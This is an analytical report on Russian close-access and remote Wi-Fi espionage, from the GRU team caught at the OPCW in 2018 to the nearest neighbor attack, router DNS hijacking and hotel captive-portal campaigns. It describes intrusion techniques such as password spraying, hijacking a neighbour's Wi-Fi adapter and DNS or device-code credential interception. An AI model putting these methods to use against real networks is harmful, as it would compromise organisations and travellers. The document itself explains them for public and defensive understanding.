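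The Russian government never publicly explained the antenna. *Spies in Netherlands for "routine trip", Russia says* (NL Times, 2018) reported the Kremlin's complaint that Western accusations were "very general in nature", but the Dutch had shown photographs, documents and dates. Because the MIVD alone controlled the seized devices, a skeptic could suspect fabrication, but the MIVD would have had to fabricate a great deal, including evidence that matched what the Canadians had found on their own network in 2016. The foreign minister, Stef Blok, said in the lower house's debate that by December Russia's only countermeasure had been to summon the Dutch ambassador.

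### Careless, or not worried about being caught?

The taxi receipt amused the press, and the broadcaster NOS asked how smart or stupid the hackers had been. Aerdts, one of several scholars whose comments Leiden University (2018) collected, pointed to the reuse of equipment from earlier operations. This mistake was more damaging than the receipt, which connected one man to a GRU building, because the reused laptop exposed operations in three other countries. A clean laptop would have limited the damage to The Hague.

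The Electrospaces post instead treats the sloppiness as a reason for more vigilance. It argues that in a hostile country, intelligence officers would have carried nothing that could identify them, so that they could plausibly deny everything. In the Netherlands, the GRU apparently did not think such precautions were worth the trouble, because it considered close-access operations fairly safe and the Dutch unlikely to catch anyone.

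The second reading explains more of the evidence. The GRU had used the same equipment on earlier trips, and there is no public sign that anyone had stopped it. The near-identical passport numbers point to an office in Moscow that processed the four men as a batch, not to carelessness by an officer in the field. The men also took some precautions, removing their trash, hiding the antenna and trying to destroy their phones. They seem to have worried about hotel staff finding traces, but hardly at all about a search by a foreign intelligence service.

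If the team expected a flight home to be the worst outcome, it was right, but that doesn't excuse all of its carelessness. Wiping a laptop between missions takes little effort, even when capture is unlikely, and Morenets had no evident operational reason to carry the receipt. The simplest explanation for both lapses may be habits formed on trips without consequences. However, the evidence comes from a single team that got caught, and a more careful team might never have appeared in the public record.

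### Why the men were sent home

The Dutch released four men who were wanted in the United States a few months later. NL Times' *Intelligence service boss wanted Russian spies out of NL* (2018) reports that Eichelsheim made the decision himself. He said the case was a counterintelligence operation, "not a police investigation", and he wanted to end the threat to the OPCW as fast as possible. Dawn's *Dutch PM defends decision not to arrest Russian spies* (2018) reports that Prime Minister Mark Rutte gave a similar answer and added that the Dutch had also wanted to learn as much as they could about the spies' activities.

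The men had diplomatic passports, but Russia had not accredited them to the Netherlands, and the broadcaster RTL concluded that they had no immunity there. In October, Bijleveld gave a legal reason for not prosecuting them, which was that they had not yet committed an offense because the MIVD had foiled the operation. Hijzen, another of the Leiden scholars, countered that espionage is a crime that requires catching someone in the act, and that the authorities had done so here.

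Bijleveld put the case differently in December, when a member of parliament asked why nobody had considered arresting the Russians or extraditing them to the United States. According to the debate record, Tweede Kamer's *Spionage door Rusland*, she answered that the MIVD is not a police service and cannot detain people. But she denied that a lack of powers was the reason, and she did not want the service to have more. She said the service disrupted the operation because that was the fastest way to protect the OPCW, and the government could not rule out very harmful consequences if the Russians carried on.

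The need to act quickly explains why the agents stepped in when they did, but not why they didn't call the police once the men were out of the car and the danger to the network had passed. Extradition was hardly an option that day, since no American charges against the team were public and the U.S. request for legal assistance didn't reach the Dutch until August 6, but a Dutch prosecution was conceivable. The Dutch public prosecutor opened an investigation after the American request, though the government did not disclose whether it covered the events of April 13.

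Another explanation, suggested by an academic quoted in DutchNews' *Dutch did not arrest alleged spy hackers due to sensitive Russian relations* (2018), is that the government wanted to protect its relations with Moscow. That may have mattered in April, when the Netherlands also had the MH17 case to pursue with Russia, but six months later the government was willing to humiliate the GRU in public. The Electrospaces post instead cites the custom that states usually send each other's spies home, which keeps intelligence methods out of court and makes it more likely that their own officers will be treated the same way. Abels, also at Leiden, recalled that governments used to do this "neatly and quietly".

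Custom seems the best explanation for sending the men home. Rutte called it the "modus operandi" in intelligence operations of this type, and Eichelsheim described it as his service's method. The MIVD also gave up less than it may seem, because it had the laptop, the phones and the antenna and could study them for months without having to justify the search to a defense lawyer.

The MIVD could also have let the operation run, as defenders sometimes do to find out what an intruder wants. The Electrospaces post suggests that it stepped in because the target was an international organization. As the host country, the Netherlands is responsible for the OPCW's safety, and it would have been hard to explain why Dutch agents had watched a break-in without stopping it. If the Russians had targeted a Dutch government agency, the MIVD might have had more freedom to wait.

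### Going public, and who noticed the team

The government kept the case secret until October 4, 2018, when it held a press conference on the same day the American indictment became public. The MIVD presented 35 slides that were unusually detailed for an intelligence service, including taxi receipts and the list of stored Wi-Fi networks. Computer Weekly reports that officials showed this detail to make it harder for Russian intelligence to operate abroad. An officer whose name and photograph have been published will find it harder to travel unnoticed.

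The Dutch also hoped to deter future operations. In its cyber strategy, which cyberwar.nl (2018) translated that November, the defense ministry cites the case and argues that a state actor will assess its risks differently if others publicly hold it accountable. But Blok told parliament that he would decide case by case whether to name an attacker, because any disclosure also shows the other side what Dutch intelligence knows. After this disclosure, the GRU could work out which devices the information had come from.

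The Dutch did not disclose how they had found the team. Agents were following the men by April 11. The presentation included a photograph of their arrival at Schiphol the day before, but the MIVD could have obtained that from airport cameras afterward. NRC suggested that the official waiting at the embassy may have given the operation away by constantly calling Moscow, if someone was listening to the calls. British intelligence may have supplied the first tip. In either case, the discovery would have come from intelligence work against the GRU and its people, not from a guard or a network monitor at the target.

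The OPCW has never claimed to have noticed the car, and there is no public evidence that its building's physical or electronic defenses detected the team, which had slept next door for three nights and aimed an antenna at the offices. In its October statement, the OPCW thanked the Netherlands and said that Dutch officials had briefed its director-general on the disrupted operation the day it issued the statement, nearly six months after the event. It may have received an earlier warning that it did not mention. It had detected other suspicious activity since early 2018 and taken measures against it.

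The GRU kept targeting the OPCW after losing the equipment. In May 2018, according to the UK government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, its hackers posed as Swiss federal authorities and sent spearphishing emails to OPCW employees. The recipients were probably due to attend a conference in Spiez, where the travelling team had planned to go next. The UK government did not disclose whether anyone clicked.

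## Other Russian operations carried out near their targets

After the Dutch exposed the GRU team in 2018, Russian intelligence services kept sending people close to their targets. In the cases made public since then, most of these people were hired locals rather than visiting GRU hackers. No government appears to have described another GRU team that flew in to break into Wi-Fi. Either the GRU stopped sending such teams, perhaps because it had learned to reach nearby networks from Russia, or nobody has caught one. The public cases don't show which explanation is right, because an operation usually comes to light only when something goes wrong.

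### FBI radios in the United States

According to former American officials, Russia ran a longer close-access operation in the United States well before the Hague trip. *Russia carried out a 'stunning' breach of FBI communications system*, a Yahoo News investigation by Dorfman, McLaughlin and Naylor (2019), described how Russian spies intercepted the communications of FBI teams that were following them. According to Engadget (2019), the breach dates to 2010 and targeted the radios of mobile surveillance teams and their backup push-to-talk phones. The equipment sat in covert listening posts inside Russian diplomatic and other government-controlled buildings, according to the Washington Examiner's *Russians pulled off ‘stunning’ breach of FBI communications*.

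A Russian officer who knew where the FBI teams were could choose a safe moment to meet a source. According to The Moscow Times (2019), the breach reportedly forced the FBI to cut off some of its Russian informants. It was also reportedly one reason the Obama administration expelled dozens of Russian diplomats and seized two Russian estates in December 2016, measures the administration had publicly linked to election hacking. A former senior official told NBC News that diplomats' wives had processed FBI radio traffic at the estates (republished by Euronews, 2019).

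It is unclear how much of the FBI's communications the Russians could understand. Schneier (2019), in *Russians Hack FBI Comms System*, noted that Yahoo implied the Russians had broken the encryption, while NBC News reported otherwise. They may only have done traffic analysis, which means learning from who transmits, when and from where, without reading the content. A Russian officer could infer from a burst of radio signals near his car that he was being followed. According to Engadget, the Russians could reportedly crack only "moderately encrypted" systems, and perhaps not in real time.

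Between March and May 2010, FBI agents in New York detected encrypted messages passing from the laptop of Anna Chapman, a Russian spy, to a minivan driven by a Russian government official. This account comes from her indictment, as reported by NBC News on Euronews. The Russians were using a short-range radio link to avoid meeting face to face, not to eavesdrop on the FBI.

The evidence for the FBI case is much weaker than that from The Hague. It comes from unnamed former officials, no court has tested it, and nothing public ties the work to Unit 26165. The Russian embassy called the accusations "groundless" and said they endangered its diplomats. The case is still the main public account of Russian close-access work on American soil, though it describes eavesdropping on FBI radio from permanent Russian properties rather than a team breaking into an office's Wi-Fi.

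### What became of the Hague team

Evgenii Serebriakov's equipment exposed operations in three other countries. He has led Sandworm, the hacking group in the GRU's Unit 74455, since spring 2022, according to an EU sanctions listing reproduced by Romania's anti-money-laundering office, ONPCSB. The listing is an official accusation and does not give the intelligence behind it. If it is correct, the GRU chose a man the Dutch had caught and photographed to lead its most destructive hackers, just as Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine was beginning. Much less is public about the later careers of Aleksei Morenets, Oleg Sotnikov and Alexey Minin.

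Dutch officials had hoped that publicity would make it harder for such officers to work abroad. It may well have done so for Serebriakov, but a commander can work from Moscow. Hackers who travel still run some risk of arrest. Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* describes how Denis Obrezko, a former employee of Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, was arrested on a trip to Thailand. He now faces up to ten years in an American prison. Eckel notes that such arrests abroad are relatively rare and that Obrezko seems to have been careless. His case is evidence about the risk of travel but not about close-access operations.

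### How the expulsions of 2022 affected the cover

In The Hague, the team relied on diplomatic passports and help from the Russian embassy. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, many European governments expelled Russian intelligence officers posing as diplomats. Visa rules also became stricter in the Schengen area, where travelers cross most internal borders without checks. The Dutch civilian intelligence service, the AIVD (2026), concludes that both changes made it harder for Russian services to operate in Europe.

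These changes would hinder a travelling team. A visa application gives the host country a name, a photograph and time to check them before the applicant arrives. The expulsions left fewer embassy staff who could meet a team, store its equipment or scout a neighborhood in advance. Local counterintelligence also had fewer suspected officers to watch, so it could watch each remaining one more closely.

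Russian services adapted partly by using what the Dutch agencies call layered networks, in which coordinators and facilitators pass instructions to low-level agents who do the work on the ground. The agencies describe these networks mainly as a tool for sabotage. But *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the annual report of the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD), also notes that the expulsions led Russian services to make more use of agents recruited online to gather information.

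Russia still uses trained officers. According to the AIVD, some work under diplomatic cover in the Netherlands and elsewhere in Europe, while others pose as scientists or journalists. In June 2022 the AIVD announced that it had stopped a Russian intelligence officer from joining the International Criminal Court in The Hague as an intern. An intern would normally have a pass and a desk, and probably a network login, so the officer would not have needed to work from a parked car with an antenna. Both Dutch agencies think low-level agents are unlikely to replace the older methods, which the MIVD considers proven and more secure.

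### The spy ring in Britain and the base near Stuttgart

Courts have thoroughly examined one case in which Russia used hired helpers. Six Bulgarians living in Britain, including a beautician and a mixed martial arts fighter, spied for Russia across Europe from August 2020 until their arrest in February 2023. Their leader, Orlin Roussev, worked from a former guesthouse in Great Yarmouth. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *How prosecutors brought a Russian spy ring operating in the UK*, he took instructions from Jan Marsalek, a go-between for Russian intelligence who is wanted in Germany and Austria over the collapse of the payments company Wirecard.

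Their plan for Patch Barracks, a US military base near Stuttgart, resembled the Hague operation but targeted phones instead of Wi-Fi. On October 19, 2022, Marsalek asked Roussev whether they could use an IMSI-catcher, which identifies nearby phones, to spy on Ukrainians at a base in Germany. The trial judge found that one aim was to identify the phones of Ukrainian soldiers believed to be training on the Patriot air-defense system (Hilliard, 2025, *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*). Russia could then try to locate the same phones after the soldiers returned to the war. This aim was realistic, since the AIVD reports that the Russian army uses hacked location data of Ukrainian soldiers in its operations.

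Two members of the ring, Biser Dzhambazov and Katrin Ivanova, flew to Stuttgart on October 31. Ivanova filmed the fences and gates, and Dzhambazov photographed the names on door buzzers. Roussev wanted places to park two cars, which the group would change every two days. He also wanted cheap used vehicles that the group could sell afterward. By November 8 the pair had chosen three sites and were discussing the delivery of batteries. In December they bought cars in Germany and a Chrysler in Britain. On February 4 Roussev told Marsalek that two people would start work with two IMSI-catchers on February 8. They were not ready to travel on February 8, and police arrested them that day.

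There is no evidence that the ring ever took an IMSI-catcher to Germany, so it probably collected no phone data at the base. The evidence for the plan itself is strong. Police recovered the messages, the devices and a car adapted to carry surveillance equipment. Roussev and Dzhambazov pleaded guilty to conspiracy to spy, and a jury convicted Ivanova unanimously after a three-month trial. The Kremlin rejects all spying allegations, according to DW's report on the sentencing.

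It is less clear which Russian service was behind the ring. The messages between Roussev and Marsalek refer to the GRU, the FSB and the defunct Soviet KGB. Hilliard attributes the work to "the Russian Intelligence Services" without specifying which one.

Police also seized four Wi-Fi Pineapples, the type of device Serebriakov carried in his backpack in The Hague. None of the six operations the judge describes involved breaking into a Wi-Fi network, so the devices' purpose is uncertain. Roussev boasted to Marsalek of having courier and food-delivery uniforms for entering buildings. On a flight from Budapest to Berlin, Ivanova saw a journalist's phone PIN, and Roussev passed it to Marsalek.

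In November 2021, during one of the London operations, two assistants of a former Kazakh politician filmed and challenged Ivan Stoyanov, the fighter, who was watching the politician's home from a parked car. He claimed to work for a nearby hospital and later put a National Health Service sign in the car. The conspiracy continued for another 15 months. Hilliard attributes the convictions to "extremely thorough and determined investigative work" but does not explain what first led police to the group.

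The Record's *Russia’s ‘outsourced’ Bulgarian spy ring sentenced to more than 50 years* connects the Kremlin's growing use of hired spies with the expulsions of 2022. Matthew Collins, a British deputy national security adviser, similarly testified at the trial that it was likely Russian services had increasingly been forced to rely on other methods, including people who were not Russian. But the ring had been working for Russia since 2020, so the expulsions cannot be why Russia hired it, although they may have made Marsalek more dependent on it by the time he wanted a team in Stuttgart.

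### Teenagers with a Wi-Fi device in The Hague

On September 22, 2025, Dutch police arrested two 17-year-old boys on suspicion of spying for Russia. According to The Moscow Times (2025), one suspect's father told the newspaper De Telegraaf that his son was accused of carrying a "Wi-Fi sniffer" past the Canadian embassy and the offices of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Eurojust, its agency for judicial cooperation. Eurojust hosts a team investigating alleged Russian war crimes in Ukraine, which would explain Russian interest in it. The Jerusalem Post, also citing De Telegraaf, reports that the father spoke of a "device or app" and said pro-Russian hackers had contacted the boys on Telegram.

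Infosecurity Magazine's *Teen Tied to Russian Hackers in Dutch Cyber Espionage Probe* reports the fuller account that prosecutors gave on October 17. They suspected three 17-year-olds. One was in contact with a hacker group affiliated with the Russian government and told the other two to map Wi-Fi networks in The Hague on several occasions. He then gave the results to his client for a fee. Prosecutors had no sign that anyone had pressured him. Police questioned the third boy and took his data storage devices, but did not arrest him because his role was limited.

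Mapping a network is much easier than breaking into it. A phone on the sidewalk can record each access point's broadcast name, security type and signal strength. An attacker could use this information to work out which networks belong to which building and where a radio would have to be to reach them. Prosecutors said only that the information could serve digital espionage and cyberattacks. They did not accuse the boys of entering a network, and Europol reported no sign of a breach, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Two Dutch teens arrested for alleged espionage using WiFi sniffers near Europol*.

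The same article credits the AIVD with the tip that led to the arrests, but prosecutors and both agencies' annual reports credit the MIVD, the service that had stopped the GRU team in 2018. The agencies also describe the client differently, though neither names the GRU. The AIVD describes it as a hacker group with Russian state support, and the MIVD as a "self-proclaimed pro-Russian hacktivist group", meaning people who present their hacking as activism. Both descriptions may be true, since the MIVD also writes that Russia supports some hackers outside the government.

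No verdict has become public, and the boys remain suspects. Two intelligence services and the prosecutors agree that someone mapped the networks for a Russian client, so that claim is fairly well supported. Both services also say the arrests prevented something worse, but do not say what.

### Suspicions that investigators could not confirm

The Dutch agencies received a growing number of reports in 2025 of drones near airports, military sites and critical infrastructure. The reports raised suspicions of Russian spying because a drone can carry a camera or a radio over a fence, but in most cases the agencies could not confirm that Russia was involved. The AIVD also cautions that a drone is not always a threat. Even a large number of sightings is therefore weak evidence of Russian close-access operations.

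Muller (2026), in *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russia parcel plot*, reports on the trial in Stuttgart of three Ukrainian men over parcels with GPS trackers. In August 2026 the court found that one of them had sent such parcels from Germany to Ukraine to scout possible sabotage targets for Russian intelligence. It sentenced him to one year and three months in prison and acquitted the other two. A parcel service carried the trackers, so nobody working for Russia had to go near the places of interest.

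The GRU's suspected role is clearer in a related sabotage case that Eurojust describes, involving parcels built to catch fire. Recruiters gave people instructions through a messaging service, divided the tasks among them and often paid in cryptocurrency. Investigators suspect that the group acted for Russian military intelligence. The case involves arson rather than espionage, but it suggests that the GRU, too, hires strangers online for work that puts them at risk of arrest.

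### Trained officers and hired locals

The Hague team had its equipment running three days after arriving at the airport. Roussev's ring had 16 weeks between Marsalek's first message about Stuttgart and the planned start, and still was not ready. The three days exclude the GRU officers' preparation in Moscow, and nobody outside Russia knows how long that took. The teenagers' alleged task needed very little skill, which may be why the client could leave it to them. Breaking into a well-protected network and staying hidden there takes more skill, and no public case shows hired locals doing that for Russia.

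Hired spies can be expensive. Roussev transferred just over €204,000 to Dzhambazov alone, and Marsalek once talked of applying for a €1 million budget to find and capture one man. Teenagers recruited on Telegram presumably cost far less, though prosecutors have not disclosed the fee. The larger advantage of hiring outsiders is that when an operation fails, Russia loses a replaceable helper rather than an officer it has spent years training, whose laptop may hold traces of earlier missions.

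Using locals also helps Moscow deny involvement. The AIVD finds that low-level agents often do not seem to know that they are working for Russia, so they cannot tell police much about who hired them. In the teenagers' case, even the two Dutch services describe the client differently. But deniability depends on how careful the helpers are. Prosecutors used a large archive of messages left by Roussev and Marsalek to trace the work to Russian intelligence, about as clearly as the passports and the taxi receipt tied the Hague team to the GRU.

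Local recruits face much harsher consequences than visiting officers if police catch them. The Dutch put four GRU officers on a plane the same day they caught them, while the six Bulgarians received prison sentences of between five and almost eleven years. Since May 2025, Dutch law has allowed up to eight years in prison for digital espionage and similar services to a foreign government, and up to twelve in the most serious cases. A resident cannot count on diplomatic cover or on the custom of sending spies home. These penalties may discourage recruits, but they do little to hinder the Russian services as long as others are willing to take the job.

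Nobody knows whether locals are also more likely to be caught, because nobody can count the operations that succeeded. A resident needs no visa, hotel room or rental car, so he leaves fewer of the records that exposed the Hague team's movements. Guards also have little reason to act when they see a boy looking at his phone outside an embassy.

Russian services can use hired spies and their own undercover teams in the same operation. In Montenegro, Roussev's group used drones and watchers on the ground to find addresses linked to Kirill Kachur, a Russian whom Moscow wanted back. A Russian undercover team then arrived, and one of the Bulgarians showed a team member the places the group had found. The hired spies had already done the slow work that neighbors might notice. A map of Wi-Fi networks could help a hacking team in much the same way, but there is no public evidence that Russia planned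 to send one to The Hague in 2025.

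## Reaching nearby networks without traveling, 2017 to 2026

Unit 26165 was probably hacking hotel networks from a distance in July 2017, nine months before the Dutch stopped its team in The Hague. Since then, Russian hackers have entered a Washington office's Wi-Fi through a computer across the street, watched traffic from thousands of home and small-office routers, and taken over guest Wi-Fi at hotels in several countries. The hackers used equipment that was already there, and there is no public sign of a Russian officer near the target in any of these cases.

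### Hotels in eight countries

SecurityWeek, citing FireEye research, reported that the 2017 intrusions affected hotels in seven European countries and one Middle Eastern country. The intrusions began with an email to a hotel employee. The attached document looked like a reservation form but installed Gamefish, one of the backdoors in the Lausanne case.

From there the hackers spread through the hotel's network and looked for the machines that controlled its guest and internal Wi-Fi, according to a FireEye analysis quoted by Security Affairs. Controlling such a machine would have put them between the guests and the internet, a position GRU officers had gone to Lausanne in person to reach. Computer Weekly reports that the hackers captured passwords crossing the network. They also gave false answers when computers tried to locate one another, which can make a computer send its login details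 to the wrong machine.

FireEye attributed the campaign to APT28 with only "moderate confidence" and did not see the hackers steal any guest's credentials at these hotels. Fortune nonetheless describes the guests as the targets. The main evidence for this is the hackers' interest in the Wi-Fi controllers, which would have been little use to someone who wanted reservation records or card numbers. The inference is reasonable, but the public evidence shows only that the hackers were preparing to spy on guests.

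Remote access to hotels did not replace travel right away. Evgenii Serebriakov's equipment was in a Kuala Lumpur hotel that December, and he went to The Hague the following April. A phishing email to a hotel works only if an employee opens the attachment, and the target may be staying at a different hotel. The OPCW's staff also worked in an office with its own network. In hindsight, a hacked computer in the hotel next door might have replaced the antenna in the car. By 2022 the unit was using that approach against an office in Washington.

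### The nearest neighbor attack

In February 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the security company Volexity detected unusual activity on the network of a client that worked on Ukraine-related projects, according to CyberInsider. Volexity has not named the client and calls it Organization A. The company published its findings in November 2024 in *The Nearest Neighbor Attack* (Koessel, Adair and Lancaster, 2024), which gave the method its name. In a nearest neighbor attack, hackers remotely take over a computer in a nearby building and use its Wi-Fi adapter to enter the target's network.

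The hackers began with password spraying, trying a few likely passwords on many accounts so that no single account would lock. They obtained three employees' passwords, according to TechTarget's *Volexity details Russia's novel 'Nearest Neighbor Attack'* (2024). Organization A's internet-facing services required multi-factor authentication, so the hackers could not log in with passwords alone, but they could use those services to check which guesses were right. The office Wi-Fi accepted the same usernames and passwords without a second step.

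Many organizations have protected Wi-Fi less strictly than email. Laptops rejoin the network many times a day, so asking for a code each time would annoy users. Being within radio range also served, in effect, as the second proof of identity. The hackers had everything else they needed to connect, but they were thousands of miles away.

To get within range, they broke into another organization, which Volexity calls Organization B. It was across the street, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Cyberspies Hacked Building Across Street From Target for Wi-Fi Attack*. On its network they found a computer with both a cable connection and a Wi-Fi adapter. An ordinary laptop plugged into a network socket at a desk fits this description. The hackers controlled the computer through the cable connection and used its free adapter to join Organization A's Wi-Fi with a stolen username and password. The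 access point could not easily distinguish this from an employee's login.

Volexity found evidence of a third victim nearby, Organization C, from which the hackers had connected to the Wi-Fi of both B and A. The hackers had entered one of the neighbors' networks through a VPN that did not require a second factor. If Organization B had discovered and cleaned the infected computer, the hackers could have used C to return to B or connect directly to A.

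An attack of this kind is hard to reconstruct from any one organization's records. At Organization A, the intrusion started as a Wi-Fi session under a valid username. The hackers had also broken into neighboring organizations, but they were mainly interested in Organization A. Organization A could not clean the neighbors' computers itself, so fully removing the hackers depended on the neighbors, which had not hired Volexity and may not have known they had been hacked.

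### How the hackers came back

The investigation lasted about a month and a half. The hackers went quiet for a month, and Volexity believed its countermeasures were working. Then the hackers returned through Organization A's guest Wi-Fi.

One system was accessible from both this network and the wired one, which held the valuable data, although the organization had thought the two were completely isolated from each other. The hackers also had credentials for an account that nobody had reset after the first intrusion. Together, these oversights let them reach the data again.

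The hackers may have had many more passwords than the original three. MITRE's *APT28 Nearest Neighbor Campaign* (2025), an entry in a public catalog of hacking techniques, records that they copied the database where a Windows network stores its users' hashed passwords. The GRU had also taken hashed passwords from the Canadian anti-doping agency in 2016. The published accounts do not explain how the hackers got the password that let them back in, or how much data they took.

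### Why attribution took until 2024

Volexity did not know at first who the hackers were. They relied heavily on tools built into Windows, a practice called living off the land, so analysts had little distinctive malware to compare with earlier cases. The hackers also erased their files with a Microsoft utility that Volexity had never seen an attacker use for this purpose.

In April 2024, Microsoft described GooseEgg, a tool Forest Blizzard had used since at least 2020 to exploit a flaw in Windows' printing software. The file names and folder paths Microsoft published matched those Volexity had found in 2022. Microsoft considered the tool unique to Forest Blizzard, so Volexity attributed the attack to that group with "high confidence".

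That confidence depends largely on Microsoft being right that nobody else had the tool. The target and timing also fit Russian military intelligence, but other services were surely interested in Ukraine that month too. MITRE's entry cites only Volexity's report, so it is not independent confirmation. The entry also extends the campaign to November 2024, which is probably the date of that report, since the intrusion and the investigation took place in 2022.

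### What the method removes and what it still needs

Volexity views a nearest neighbor attack as effectively a close-access operation in which "the risk of being physically identified or detained has been removed." The hackers need no passports, hotel rooms or rental car, and the host country cannot seize their laptops. They can also take longer, because a hacked computer may stay useful until someone finds the intrusion or replaces the machine, whereas the team in The Hague had train tickets out of the city for the following week.

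The hackers still need a login that the Wi-Fi accepts. In Washington they guessed passwords, which would not have worked if every device had needed its own certificate to join the network. They also need a neighbor they can hack that has a suitable computer switched on and within range. A dense office district may have dozens of candidates, but a building on its own grounds may have none, especially since a laptop's small antenna has a much shorter range than the panel antenna in The Hague.

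A travelling team can choose where to park, but remote hackers have to use whatever computer they manage to break into. These hackers broke into at least two other organizations to reach one target. That is a lot of work for one network, and each extra intrusion gives someone another chance to notice. Still, if an attempt fails, they lose little and can try the next neighbor.

Wi-Fi maps like those teenagers allegedly made in The Hague in 2025 could help hackers choose which neighbor to break into. The hackers in Washington did not need to send anyone to map the networks because, according to MITRE, they used a computer they had already compromised to collect information about wireless connections within its range.

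### Routers in homes and small offices

A router gives an attacker a better position than a neighbor's laptop because everyone on the network sends their traffic through it. Unit 26165 had earlier used routers partly to hide where its attacks came from. According to the Justice Department, a court-authorized operation in January 2024 neutralized a network of hundreds of home and small-office routers that the unit used for this purpose. In its next known router campaign, the unit spied on the people using the routers.

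Microsoft disclosed in April 2026 that Forest Blizzard had been hijacking DNS settings on a large scale since at least August 2025, and it identified more than 200 affected organizations and 5,000 affected consumer devices. The hackers pointed vulnerable routers to their own DNS servers, and laptops and phones picked up the new settings automatically when they joined the network. Krebs on Security reports that the hackers did not need to install malware on the routers, most of which were outdated or no longer received security updates.

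Lumen, an internet backbone company, tracked the growth of the campaign, which it calls FrostArmada. In May 2025 one of the hackers' servers began receiving lookups from a router associated with the government of Afghanistan. A second Afghan government body and a few firewalls in Italy followed. On August 5 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) exposed a different Forest Blizzard tool for stealing Microsoft logins. The activity spread worldwide the next day, and Lumen concludes that the hackers quickly switched methods. That may be right, but one day is very little time to prepare a worldwide campaign. The hackers had probably been planning to expand already, and the NCSC's report may at most have determined when they did.

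Other agencies put the start earlier. The FBI's *Russian GRU Exploiting Vulnerable Routers to Steal Sensitive Information* (2026) dates the credential theft and router exploitation to at least 2024. The estimates may cover different stages, with small operations in 2024 and early 2025 and mass hijacking from August.

Between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, Lumen saw more than 290,000 internet addresses contact the hackers' DNS servers at least once. About 40,000 did so at least five times, and 18,000 at least ten times. Lumen has moderate confidence that those 18,000 were victims. The 18,000 figure in news reports is therefore an estimate of how many networks the hackers could observe. They stole passwords or tokens from fewer, and nobody has published how many.

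### From watching to intercepting

In The Hague, the GRU picked an organization and then looked for a way into its network, but in the router campaign it broke into whatever routers were vulnerable and then looked for interesting people behind them. The FBI writes that the GRU "indiscriminately compromised" a wide pool of victims and filtered them, with particular interest in military, government and critical infrastructure information. The NCSC also believes the hijacking was opportunistic, according to its advisory, which Wired-Gov reproduces in *APT28 exploit routers to enable DNS hijacking operations* (2026).

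Most people on a hijacked network would have noticed nothing, because the hackers only watched which domain names users' devices looked up. Over several weeks, these lookups could show which email provider a household used or which employer's systems someone logged in to from home. They were probably enough to distinguish a government ministry from a small business.

For a few victims, the server gave false answers to some lookups, which sent their devices to the hackers' machine. The browser still displayed the correct web address, so checking it, the usual advice against fake login pages, would not have helped. According to Lumen, the hackers gave false answers only for names connected with logging in. Microsoft saw them target Outlook's web version and, separately, servers belonging to at least three government organizations in Africa.

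The only visible sign was the browser's warning about an invalid certificate. If the victim clicked past it, the hackers' machine passed the traffic on to the real service, and the login worked as usual, including the second factor. The hackers could then copy the resulting token and read the traffic.

Lumen calls the attack "nearly invisible" and says it required no interaction from the user, but its description includes this warning. Lumen seems to mean that the victim did not have to open a phishing email or visit a suspicious website. There are no public figures on how many people ignored the warning, but some must have, because the FBI reports that the GRU obtained passwords, tokens and emails.

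Lumen suspected that connections from the interception servers to email services were signs of hijacked accounts, so it used them to look for likely victims. These connections led to foreign ministries and national police in North Africa, Central America and Southeast Asia, but most of the victims were associated with third-party IT companies, hosting firms and small cloud providers in Europe. It is hard to tell from such a connection whose account it was.

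In April 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI announced a court-authorized operation to neutralize the American part of the network, which covered more than 23 states, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Thwarts DNS Hijacking Network Controlled by Russian APT28 Hackers*. Lumen says it and its partners took the hackers' infrastructure offline. Microsoft warns that correcting a router's settings does not remove a hacker who has already stolen a user's credentials. Lumen expects the group to continue by other means.

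The danger such a campaign poses to an organization with a specific secret depends partly on luck. A well-defended employer may or may not have an engineer with a ten-year-old router at home. Microsoft warns that a hacked home network can expose a company's cloud data even when the company's own systems are secure. In 2018 the GRU would have had to send someone to that engineer's street to listen to the Wi-Fi. Through the router, it could watch from Russia, but only if it could hack that router.

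### Hotel Wi-Fi again, without a team in the hotel

The next campaign used the technique at hotels again. *DNS Poisoning Tactics Expand to Hospitality Wi-Fi*, a July 2026 report by Capraro, Vaughn and colleagues for the security company ReliaQuest, described how hackers had taken over the devices that run guest Wi-Fi and its captive portals. ReliaQuest found compromised devices in several American cities, India and Saudi Arabia, mostly at hotels. Microsoft later traced the activity to early May and named it CaptiveCrunch.

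A captive portal device usually handles DNS lookups for every guest, so one break-in exposed everyone who connected. Setting a laptop to use a different DNS server did not protect it, because an ordinary lookup still crosses the hotel's network unencrypted and the hackers could forge the reply. In roughly a third of the cases, they also tried to route most of a device's application traffic through their own machine, though ReliaQuest could not confirm that this worked.

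The hackers also found ways around the certificate problem. They sent some guests to imitation Microsoft pages at addresses they had registered themselves, for which they could get valid certificates. Others saw a genuine Microsoft page that asked for a code, and entering it logged the hackers in. The request may have seemed normal to guests who had just connected to hotel Wi-Fi and expected to fill in a form. It involved no suspicious email or link, and ReliaQuest points out that the hackers did not have to decrypt anything.

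The people at risk came from finance, law, health care, energy, retail and other industries. ReliaQuest concluded that the hackers were after business travelers in general, while Microsoft describes the campaign as "widespread but targeted". Both descriptions could be true if the hackers hijacked every guest's lookups and then chose whom to attack. A control panel that ReliaQuest examined had settings for making that choice, including a list of the internet addresses allowed to open its pages.

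Microsoft also reports that the hackers used AI to support much of this activity, and it thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation.

### A different Russian service

ReliaQuest thought the campaign resembled APT28's router hijacking but did not attribute it to that group. The infrastructure was different, and the hackers redirected all lookups instead of selected ones, which ReliaQuest took as a possible sign of a less skilled or less careful group. Microsoft attributes the campaign to Storm-2945, which it considers part of the SVR's Midnight Blizzard.

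Microsoft's attribution is stronger. ReliaQuest compared only techniques, which other hackers can copy. Microsoft also compared the hackers' choice of victims and email collection methods with those of another Midnight Blizzard group. The differences ReliaQuest noticed make more sense if two separate services were at work. Still, the American and British governments have linked only Midnight Blizzard as a whole to the SVR. The connection between Midnight Blizzard and the hotel hackers is Microsoft's own assessment.

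It isn't known whether the SVR learned the technique from the GRU. The hotel campaign began about a month after Microsoft, the FBI and the NCSC publicly explained how the GRU hijacked routers, so the SVR's hackers may have read about it there. They may also have developed it independently or been working on it for months. Exposing the GRU's network did not stop a second Russian service from using a similar method.

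### How the hackers got into the portals

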